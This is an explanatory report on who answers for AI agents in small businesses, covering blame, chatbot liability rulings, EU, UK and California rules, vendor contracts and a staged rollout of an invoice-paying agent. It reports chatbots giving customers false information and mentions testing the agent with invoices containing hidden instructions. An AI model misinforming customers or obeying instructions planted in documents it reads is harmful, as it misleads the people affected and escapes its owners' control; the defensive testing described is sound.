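Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that people can take the blame for automated systems they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

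One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of a crucial water level, so the operators misjudged the problem and shut off pumps they should have left running. Managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming it primarily on human error.

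Elish finds a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take control in a situation they did not understand. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators and pilots made mistakes. She objects that the blame did not reflect how many other people had shaped the situation. She chose these cases to explain an idea, so they cannot show how often people are blamed this way. The wholesaler's bookkeeper could easily end up in the same position, because someone who has to approve 600 payments a month will miss errors, and the log will contain their name beside each one.

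In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum raised the contrary worry, that so many people contribute to a computer system that nobody seems responsible for the harm it does. She called this the problem of many hands. Her example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software led to massive overdoses in the 1980s. Everyone from programmers to executives had played a part. Elish treats the same machine as an exception to her own pattern, because the press and the lawsuits blamed the manufacturer and its software instead of the technicians. Operators can therefore escape unfair blame while it remains unclear who inside the manufacturer should answer for the harm.

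Named ownership deals fairly well with the problem of many hands. After the Saturday payments, the software company, the contractor and the operations manager could each argue that someone else should have prevented the loss. But the operations manager, as the owner named in the record, must still explain what happened, recover the money and change the limits, even if no one decides whose fault it was.

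Naming an owner gives less protection against a moral crumple zone, and it can create one. Suppose the managing director named the bookkeeper as owner, refused to pay for an alert and insisted on approving any decision to stop the agent. The wholesaler would have an owner on record, but the bookkeeper would be a scapegoat for failures they had little means to notice and no authority to stop.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) draws on two conditions that philosophers commonly set for moral responsibility. The person must have understood the situation well enough, and their actions must have contributed to the outcome. The operations manager meets both conditions for the overnight schedule because they chose it and knew what it allowed. The bookkeeper in the scapegoat example understood the danger but had no power to remove it.

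The same researchers tested how a lack of choice affects people's own sense of responsibility. In their experiment, 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone and had to respond to ten emergencies. An AI system let them choose among six, four or two actions, or gave them only one, and in the last emergency the drone crashed whatever they did. Those with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

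Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. A bookkeeper who can approve or reject a payment has a more meaningful choice, because rejecting it keeps the money in the account. But if the managing director always overrules rejections, the bookkeeper is in much the same position as the people with one button. The volunteers in the study faced no real consequences, and it measured how responsible they felt, not whom others would blame.

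The "Risks accepted" field on the wholesaler's record is meant to guard against scapegoating. If the operations manager asks for a same-day delay and the managing director decides it costs too much, the managing director's name goes beside the risk of running without it. An owner who lacks the time, budget or power to do the job should be able to decline it, and the agent should not run until someone who has all three accepts.

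### Does naming an owner change outcomes?

No published study appears to compare agents that have a named owner with agents that don't. IMDA and the six agencies recommend assigning responsibility clearly, but neither they nor PwC offer measurements of its effect.

The closest evidence comes from medicine and is discouraging. In April 2014, England's National Health Service introduced a named accountable GP (family doctor) for every patient aged 75 or over, hoping that patients would see the same doctor more often and need fewer emergency admissions. *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care* (Tammes, Payne and colleagues, 2019) compared the two years before the change with the two years after it, using a random sample of 27,500 older patients.

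| | Aged 75 or over, with a named GP | Under 75, outside the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity score before (1 = always the same doctor) | 0.434 | 0.422 |
| Continuity score after | 0.403 | 0.397 |

Continuity fell in both groups, with no significant difference between the declines. Emergency admissions rose in both groups, and more among the older patients, although this may reflect their age and not the scheme.

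GP practices had to tell each patient the doctor's name and record that they had done so. By April 2016 they had informed 97 per cent of the patients concerned, but patients might still see other doctors at the practice. The scheme made no difference, and Tammes and colleagues could not determine why from their data because they could not identify which doctor was assigned to which patient. A GP's work is also very different from running an invoice agent. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a company will gain much by naming an owner and changing nothing else.

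The six agencies advise organisations to rehearse their response to a compromised agent, and a small company like the wholesaler can do this with a single phone call. The managing director could trigger a false alert without warning one Saturday night and measure how long it takes someone to disable the agent. If nobody has done so by Monday, the wholesaler should stop the agent from making payments outside office hours.

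## What does the law require of the business that uses the system?

The wholesaler's one-page record makes Helen Marsh answerable to the managing director, but it does not bind anyone outside the company. A supplier, a job applicant or a regulator will usually pursue the company rather than her. What they can demand depends on where the company operates and whether its AI agent makes decisions about people.

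### Responsibility to customers and suppliers

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount afterwards. According to another page on the site, he could not claim it afterwards, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which ruled in his favour on 14 February 2024.

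Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found negligent misrepresentation, as Sookman (2024) explains in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline owed the customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect him to check one part of its website against another. The damages were $650.88 (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*), and the total with fees was 812.02 Canadian dollars (PYMNTS, 2026, *Courts to Companies*).

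The case is famous but weak as a precedent. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares the tribunal to Ontario's Small Claims Court, and the tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case did not test whether careful training and checking would have been a defence. Sookman later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association article, the chatbot was not built with AI. If so, the ruling applies an existing rule about automated tools and does not settle anything new about language models.

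On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled in a case about an AI chatbot. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, used the chatbot on its website to answer questions and offer appointments. When asked about the company's two managing directors, who are doctors, the chatbot called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, although neither had completed specialist training. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment.

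Aesthetify's defence had three parts, and the court rejected all of them:

- The chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's conduct. The court replied that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. The proof was that, after the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a word filter.
- A contractor had built and trained the chatbot, using only the company's own accurate texts. The court attributed the contractor's work to the company.
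- Customers know that chatbots make mistakes. The court found no evidence for this and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

The court ordered the company to stop making the claims and to pay €260 in costs. It did not decide what would happen if a user had provoked a false answer with a leading question. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final in June 2026, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. A Munich decision of 28 May, LG München I (2026), similarly treats the AI summaries in a search engine as the operator's own content.

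A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user the wrong address for a university campus, then promised to pay him ¥100,000 if the information was wrong. According to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the chatbot's provider, and that a provider must take reasonable measures but need not guarantee accuracy. Neither side appealed. However, the defendant developed a general-purpose chatbot, while Air Canada and Aesthetify were giving customers information about their own services. A wholesaler whose chatbot promises a refund is in a position much closer to Air Canada's.

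These cases concern statements. Older cases are better precedents for an agent that acts. Sookman cites a 1972 case in which an American appeal court held an insurer to a policy its computer had renewed. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that an exchange breached its contract by reversing automated cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market rate. Both systems followed fixed rules, so a court might treat a language model differently. Still, a wholesaler that let its agent place orders should assume that a mistaken order for 1,000 lamps could be binding.

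The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The rule therefore covers businesses that deploy AI as well as those that build it. It became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants can still raise other defences under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

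Suppose the invoice agent leaks Northgate Lighting's confidential prices and Northgate sues in California. The wholesaler could not use the defence that the agent acted on its own, but it could still try to show that the leak came from Northgate's own hacked mailbox. Northgate would still have to prove its case, because the statute removes that defence without making the wholesaler liable for everything its agent does. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no American decision as of June 2026 that matched the Canadian and German ones.

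### When the EU AI Act requires a person

The EU AI Act of 2024 reserves its main human oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. These are either AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, or AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, employee evaluation and assessing a person's creditworthiness. A system for a listed use can be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

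Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 14, they should also remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone does not make reviewers catch errors.

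Article 26 covers the deployer. A company that uses a high-risk system has to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need;
- make sure that the data it feeds in is relevant and representative, so far as it controls that data;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities;
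- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell employees and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

The Act doesn't require the overseer to have a particular certificate or job title. At a 40-person company, the overseer could be the office manager if she knows what the job requires, has learned how the system fails and can overrule it. If the managing director reverses every objection she makes, she lacks the authority that Article 26 requires.

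None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The industry federation FEDIL says the delay gives time for technical standards, guidelines and national authorities to be ready. A system on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) puts in August 2030.

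Small companies are especially likely to overlook Article 25. Under this article, a business that uses a general-purpose assistant for a high-risk purpose the provider did not intend can legally become the provider itself. If the wholesaler used its ordinary office assistant to choose the best ten CVs from a pile, it could take on a provider's duties, including technical documentation and risk management. If it instead bought a product sold for recruitment, most of that work would stay with the product's provider.

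### Decisions that software makes alone

Data protection law already restricts automated decisions, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

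Guidelines that European regulators endorsed in 2018 say that human review takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the oversight is meaningful and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. Having someone click "approve" is not enough. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a ranking of job applicants could count as the decision if the manager never looks below the top ten.

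The United Kingdom used to have nearly the same rule. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now "solely" automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) notes that the more permissive approach does not cover special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Job applications often contain such data, for example when an applicant mentions an illness to explain a gap in employment.

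"Meaningful" is open to interpretation. The UK government may define it further by regulation, and the Information Commissioner's Office opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026. The EU text may also change through a separate package of data and cybersecurity reforms, which Freshfields expects to be agreed in the first half of 2027.

California's newest rule is narrower. SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers discipline and dismissal. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for such a decision. An employer that relies "primarily" on one may use the result only after a person corroborates it from the underlying data or from other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews.

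National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. The timecards alone would support that finding. But if the employee's file shows that the absences were protected leave, the employer cannot use the finding to discipline or dismiss the employee.

The statute does not define "primarily", so employers will have to wait for the courts to decide how much reliance is too much. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) names the state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors as enforcers. Two published accounts give 1 July 2027 as the law's start date, but the article with the timecard example gives 1 January 2027, so a cautious employer would prepare for the earlier date.

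| | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since May 2018 | Since 5 February 2026 | From 2027 |
| Decisions covered | Any with a legal or similarly significant effect | Any with a legal or similarly significant effect | Discipline and dismissal |
| May software decide alone? | Only by contract, law or explicit consent | Usually yes, with safeguards | No |
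| What the person can obtain | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision | A written notice, a human contact and, on request, a description of their data |
| Covers hiring? | Yes | Yes | No |

For political reasons, SB 947 does not cover hiring. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the version Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered nearly all employment decisions, and independent contractors as well as employees. California employers that screen applicants with AI must still obey the state's discrimination law, which has included regulations on automated systems since October 2025.

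### Assigning oversight is different from making someone liable

The AI Act makes the deployer responsible for assigning oversight to a competent person. If the company assigns nobody, or somebody without training, the authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a small or mid-sized company, the maximum is the lower of the two. The Act sets no fine for an overseer who misses an error. Helen Marsh likewise takes on a responsibility within the company when she signs the accountability record. Her signature does not make her liable for the company's debts to suppliers, although she could be personally liable for her own fraud.

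Some laws hold individuals responsible. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime applies to banks, insurers and most other firms that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates. It began with banks in March 2016 and was extended to most of the remaining firms in December 2019. Regulators must approve the people in the most senior roles, and each of them has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area of responsibility, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The government consulted on simplifying the regime in July 2025.

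The case of Carlos Abarca shows how this works when a firm buys technology from a supplier. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. The move went badly wrong, and many customers lost access to their accounts. A supplier had built and run the system, but in April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised that supplier properly. The regulator did not need to show that he had caused the faults.

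The regime would apply to a small lender or insurance broker that the FCA regulates, but not to the wholesaler, which is not a financial firm. At the lender or broker, the person responsible for an agent might be risking their career as well as a month of poor results.

The German chatbot case falls between the two. DLA Piper writes that the court held the two doctors responsible, but the judgment is against their company. If the company culpably breaks the court's order, it faces a fine of up to €250,000, or the court can order up to six months' detention, which the doctors would serve as managing directors. They would be detained for breaking the order, not for the chatbot's original mistake.

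### What a vendor contract can and cannot shift

The wholesaler and its vendor can agree by contract which of them bears a cost, but they cannot take away the rights of people who never signed it. Aesthetify's contractor may owe Aesthetify money, but that did not help the company against the consumer association. The deployer also remains responsible for the duties a statute places on it, even if a vendor trains the overseer or stores the logs.

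Vendors can sometimes face claims from outsiders too. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers, on the theory that it acted as their agent. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable. A claim against the vendor also does not release the employer, because both can be liable for the same rejection.

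The terms below matter most. The time limits are suggestions.

| Term | What to ask for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | A readable copy of every action and approval, available after the contract ends | Without it, the company may be unable to explain a payment or a rejection |
| Incident notice | Notice within 24 hours of a breach or a stolen token | Under the EU and UK GDPR, a company normally has 72 hours after learning of a reportable breach to tell the regulator |
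| Changes of model | 30 days' notice and a chance to test the new version | Tests of the old model may not hold for the new one |
| Data use | No training on the company's data, a list of subcontractors, and deletion at the end | Invoices reveal prices, and applications reveal private lives |
| Liability cap | A cap at least as high as the worst plausible loss | Many standard contracts limit liability to a year's fees |

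If the vendor handles personal data on the company's behalf, Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract under which the vendor acts only on the company's instructions, keeps the data secure, gets the company's permission before using subcontractors, and deletes or returns the data when the service ends.

Suppose the wholesaler pays $300 a month for its invoice agent (an illustrative price) and the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees. The wholesaler could then recover at most $3,600. The worst weekend loss on the accountability record is $10,000, so the wholesaler would bear at least $6,400 of it even if the vendor admitted fault. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, such as profit lost when a supplier holds back a delivery.

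A 40-person company will rarely persuade a large software vendor to rewrite its terms, but it can compare vendors' terms before buying or change what the agent may do. Cutting the daily payment limit from $5,000 to $1,800 would reduce the worst weekend loss to $3,600, which equals the cap, but most of the small invoices would then have to wait for the bookkeeper. Stopping weekend payments would be less disruptive. Insurance may cover part of any remaining loss. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London introduced a policy in May 2025 for claims against businesses whose AI tools perform badly, though such a policy may not cover money the company pays out by mistake.

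### The invoice agent and the applicant screener

Suppose the wholesaler advertises a warehouse job and receives 200 applications. An agent rejects 180 and sends the other 20 to the office manager, who hires one. Although a person made the hire, software alone rejected the 180, so each of those applicants can claim the protection of Article 22, the rule on automated decisions.

The office manager could also review the rejections. If she spent ten seconds on each, she would finish in half an hour, but her review would probably fail any test of meaningful involvement. Spending five minutes on each would take 15 hours, which may cancel the time the agent saved. The company would then have reason to ask whether it needed the agent for a job it fills once a year.

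| | Invoice agent | Applicant screener |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Mostly companies, and a few sole traders | Individuals looking for work |
| EU AI Act | Not a high-risk use | Normally high-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Automated decisions in the EU and UK | The rules rarely apply | The rules apply if nobody meaningfully reviews a rejection |
| California | No autonomy defence since 1 January 2026 | No autonomy defence; discrimination law also applies |
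| Duty to inform people | General privacy notice | Also notice that AI helps to decide, and in the EU a right to an explanation |

The wholesaler has fewer duties when it uses the invoice agent, because a wrong payment mainly costs the wholesaler money and suppliers can enforce their debts in the usual way. Ordinary data protection law still applies, since invoices contain the names and contact details of suppliers' staff. The duties would also change if the agent's task changed. If the operations manager used the agent's records to score buyers on their ordering mistakes, the wholesaler would be using AI to evaluate employees, which is on the high-risk list.

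If a person meaningfully reviewed every rejection, the screener would fall outside Article 22, but it would normally stay on the AI Act's list, because the Act covers systems that help with hiring decisions as well as those that make them. The wholesaler could narrow the task instead. If the job requires a forklift licence, the agent could mark the applications that do not mention one, and the office manager could check those herself before rejecting anyone. She would then read the remaining applications, which the agent would not have scored.

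## How can a small or mid-sized organisation put this in place?

The wholesaler has 40 staff, an outside IT contractor and no security staff. It can still give its invoice agent firm limits, a reviewer and a named owner within about six weeks. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many companies of its size would have to put basic security in place first.

### AI and agents in firms of different sizes

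In official statistics, a small company usually has 10 to 49 employees and a medium one has 50 to 249. Small firms use AI about a third as often as large ones.

| Share of firms using AI | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD countries, 2025 | 17% | 30% | 52% |
| Ireland, 2025 | 17% | 29% | 58% |
| United Kingdom, late 2025 | Not given separately | 39% | 45% |

Across the OECD, the share of small firms using AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but the gap between small and large firms grew from 23 to 35 percentage points. The OECD figures for small and medium firms come from *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), and the figure for large firms comes from the International Council for Small Business (ICSB). The Irish figures come from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO). The British figures come from the *Cyber security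 breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a survey of 2,112 businesses by the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among American firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. The wholesaler is in the larger group, although the trade publication Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) reports that wholesalers as a whole are behind the average business in adopting AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of the same Census survey, found that 57 per cent of American firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

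All these figures include companies that only draft emails with AI, so they are a poor guide to how many run agents. The CSO's figure is a little more useful. It found that 6.2 per cent of Irish firms use AI to automate workflows or help make decisions, but that includes software that isn't an agent.

Bianchini and colleagues surveyed 2,018 small and medium firms in 12 countries and found that 3.6 per cent of those using AI had agents, typically for jobs with several steps, such as managing bookings, invoices or marketing campaigns. That is only about 45 firms, and the report does not divide them by size. The sample also isn't representative, because the firms were customers of online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten, and 1,376 of them were Japanese. Sixty-one per cent of the firms surveyed used AI, more than three times the official share for small firms, so agents were probably rarer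 among small firms in general. The number of firms with agents may have grown since the survey closed in early 2026.

### Access controls and written policies

The British survey gives the clearest comparison of security by firm size. Micro businesses have fewer than 10 employees.

| Share of UK businesses | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require two-factor login for some networks or applications | 43% | Not given | 79% | 90% |
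| Have a formal cyber security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Review the security risks of direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Use an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

Two-factor (or multi-factor) login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. The main report gives no separate figure for small firms, but theirs is probably between those for micro and medium firms.

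DSIT found that the share of small firms with a formal policy fell from 59 to 52 per cent in a year, and the share that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48 to 41 per cent. A company may not maintain the rules it writes, which is a good reason to give the agent's permissions an expiry date.

Bianchini and colleagues found that only 13 per cent of the firms in their sample regularly review what their staff can access. In the other firms, an AI agent that uses an employee's account could have permissions that were granted years ago and never removed.

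Rules about AI are uncommon. Among British businesses that use AI, are adopting it or are considering it, 24 per cent have security practices for its risks and 31 per cent have no plans to introduce any. DSIT's main report does not break these figures down by business size. According to OECD's *Generative AI and the SME workforce*, a third or fewer of the small and medium firms using generative AI train their staff, set internal guidelines or look into the legal issues. The survey by Bianchini and colleagues found that 70 per cent of AI users have an AI strategy, but this figure comes from a question about how the firm was introducing AI, and "bottom-up" was one of the answers that counted as a strategy. A firm with no written rules could give that answer.

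### What is different in a small company

In a small British business, the main person responsible for cyber security is most often a general office manager. At the wholesaler, the office manager, Paul Okoro, also changes suppliers' bank details and is the agent's deputy owner. When he goes on holiday, the company loses cover for all three jobs. It should therefore list the jobs as well as the people, and name a stand-in for each job.

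Small companies often share accounts to save money or trouble. If five people sign in to the invoice mailbox with one password, the company has to decide whose phone receives the code when it turns on two-factor login. It can solve this by giving each person their own login with access to the mailbox.

Staff also connect tools themselves, as the Vercel employee did. In the Japanese part of the OECD survey, firms that adopted digital tools from the bottom up were more likely to use AI than firms with no clear process, while firms that adopted them from the top down did not clearly differ from that group. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the managing director may not know about every AI tool with access to company data.

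Sometimes the software lacks a control that the company needs. A medium-sized wholesale or retail business told DSIT's interviewers that its new customer database did not support multi-factor login. The business had raised the problem beforehand but bought the product anyway. Small buyers can seldom make a vendor add a feature, so they are better off testing for it before they sign.

An outside IT provider can monitor the systems at night, which no one at a 40-person wholesaler will do. But if the provider holds the only administrator account, the wholesaler cannot remove a connection or disable the agent without phoning someone who may not answer. The managing director should therefore have a second administrator account for emergencies, with its own second factor. The provider's technicians should each sign in under their own names, so that the log shows who changed a setting.

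Being small has advantages too. Helen Marsh, the agent's owner, can ask the bookkeeper why a payment looks odd and change a limit the same afternoon. A small organisation also has fewer systems to connect. The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind* reports that 41 per cent of small EU firms, compared with 89 per cent of large ones, use enterprise resource planning software, which joins up functions such as purchasing and accounts. But a firm without such software may keep its purchase orders in a spreadsheet, where it is hard to let an agent read one column and not another.

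### Six weeks at the wholesaler

IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously, because nobody can foresee every risk. The plan below applies this advice to the invoice agent. All times and figures are illustrative.

| Week | Step | Who does it, and for how long | Result that permits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List all existing connections and switch off unused ones | Contractor, 6 hours; Helen Marsh, 4 hours | Every remaining connection has a purpose and a person who needs it |
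| 2 | Turn on two-factor login and backups; create the agent's account | Contractor, 10 hours; all 40 staff, 15 minutes each | Every login needs a second factor, a restored backup opens, and the agent's account is refused whatever it should not reach |
| 3 to 5 | Run the agent read-only and compare its proposals with the bookkeeper's decisions | Helen Marsh, 2 hours a week | At most six wrong proposals among about 343 small invoices, and none caused by hidden instructions |
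| End of 5 | Test stopping the agent | Helen Marsh, Paul Okoro and the contractor, 1 hour each | Marsh and Okoro can each stop it within ten minutes without help |
| 6 | Allow limited payments and test recovery | Bookkeeper, 2 hours; contractor, 3 hours; Helen Marsh, 1 hour | Every payment is correct, made once and in the log |

#### Weeks 1 and 2: clearing up

The contractor can export lists of connected applications from the office software, the accounting package and any automation service. Helen Marsh should also look through the company card statements, because a $20 monthly subscription may be for a tool that nobody mentioned. The first connections to remove are those made by former employees. Switching the others off is safer than deleting them straight away, because some run only at the end of the month and look unused until then.

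This comes before two-factor login because a second factor stops a thief who has a password but not one who has a stolen access token, as in the Drift case. If the wholesaler turned on two-factor login but left 20 forgotten connections in place, each could still be a way in.

The backup should be kept under a separate login, so that neither the agent nor the contractor's everyday account can delete it. DSIT found that 88 per cent of British businesses have some kind of backup, but having one does not prove that it works. To test the backup, the contractor should restore last month's accounts to a separate location, and the bookkeeper should check that the balances are right.

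Once the agent has its own account, the contractor tests that the account cannot open the payroll, read another mailbox, add a supplier, change bank details or release a payment. The contractor should send these requests directly, using the agent's credentials. Asking the agent to try them would be a weaker test, because the model might decline a request that its account permits.

#### Weeks 3 to 5: reading without paying

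A small business in DSIT's interviews wanted something like an accountancy qualification for AI before giving it access to the company's spreadsheets. The nearest thing the wholesaler can arrange is a read-only trial, in which the agent reads invoices and orders and lists the payments it proposes, while the bookkeeper pays everything as before.

The bookkeeper must not see the list until the day's payments are finished, because automation bias could lead them to agree with it when it is wrong. Helen Marsh then settles each disagreement from the order and the delivery record, since the bookkeeper may have made the mistake. She also checks about ten invoices a week on which the bookkeeper and the list agree, and adds a few test invoices that contain hidden instructions.

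About 430 invoices arrive in fifteen working days, and about 343 of them are below $400. The smaller invoices matter most because the agent will later pay them without approval. Requiring a perfect record would be unrealistic. If the agent's error rate is 1 per cent, as the $400 review threshold assumes, and its errors are independent, it has only a 3 per cent chance of getting all 343 right. If the trial allows up to six errors, an agent with a 1 per cent error rate passes about 94 per cent of the time, and one with a 3 per cent error rate passes about 11 per cent of the time.

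If there are seven errors, the company should find the cause, fix it and start a new count. Carrying on until the average looks better would make the test meaningless. The company should also start again if the vendor changes the model during the test.

#### The end of week 5: stopping

The company should test the emergency stop before the agent can move money. Helen Marsh uses her phone to disable the agent's identity and suspend its payments, while the contractor watches without helping. Paul Okoro then does the same. The contractor keeps sending harmless read requests with the agent's existing token and notes how long they work. If the accounting package accepts that token for another 50 minutes, the company must include that delay in the emergency instructions.

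A company that prefers the stricter advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners can stop here and have a person release every payment.

#### Week 6: the first payments

Helen Marsh, Paul Okoro and the managing director sign the accountability record before the first payment. The agent may then pay matching invoices of up to $400 each for one week, during office hours only, with a daily limit of $1,000. That allows about 25 payments averaging $200 over the week, and the bookkeeper checks each one the same day.

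After 25 correct payments, the long-run error rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent. But the week can show whether the money reaches the right accounts, the log is complete and the limits hold. The contractor should also interrupt the connection just after one payment to check that the agent does not pay the invoice again.

To test recovery, the contractor restores Tuesday's version of the accounts to a separate copy, and the bookkeeper re-enters Wednesday's payments there from the bank statement. Helen Marsh can also arrange with Northgate Lighting to send it $10 and get it back, to see how long a return takes. If all of this works, the daily cap rises to the $5,000 in the permission table.

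#### Is it worth the trouble?

The six-week set-up takes about 20 hours of the contractor's time and 25 hours of staff time. At $100 an hour for the contractor and $36 for staff, it costs $2,900. Afterwards, the company saves $1,440 a month because the bookkeeper no longer checks small invoices. But each month it pays $300 for the agent and $216 for six hours of the owner's time, and loses $672 to errors the bookkeeper would have caught. The remaining $252 a month repays the set-up cost in about a year.

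The saving could be larger, since processing an invoice by hand may take longer than the assumed five minutes. However, the costs are only slightly lower for a smaller business. A company with 60 invoices a month would save about $144 on checking but still pay $300 for the software, so it would do better without the agent. It should still do the work of the first two weeks, except for creating the agent's account.

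### Settings in common office software

Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and the automation service Zapier all let a company control connections to other software, with differences in detail.

| | Restrict | Log | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Stop staff from connecting outside applications, or send their requests to an administrator | Sign-ins and new grants of access | Disable or remove the application |
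| Google Workspace | Trust, limit or block each outside application | Which user gave which application access | Block the application, or withdraw one user's grant |
| Zapier | Limit which applications staff may connect, on some plans | The runs of each automated workflow | Delete the connection, then withdraw access in the connected application as well |

The price of the plan makes a difference. In 2025 companies on any Microsoft 365 business plan could require two-factor login, but rules that depend on a person's device or location needed a higher tier, which came with Business Premium. Google kept similar rules mostly for its enterprise editions, and Zapier kept restrictions on which applications staff may connect for its Enterprise plan. Vendors often move features between plans, so the contractor should test the company's own subscription:

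1. Sign in as an ordinary employee and try to connect an unapproved application. The software should refuse or ask an administrator.
2. Connect an approved application, then find that event in the log and note how long the log keeps it.
3. Withdraw the application's access and measure how long it can still read data.

If the log keeps events for only seven days, someone has to export it every week, or the company may discover a problem after the evidence has been deleted.

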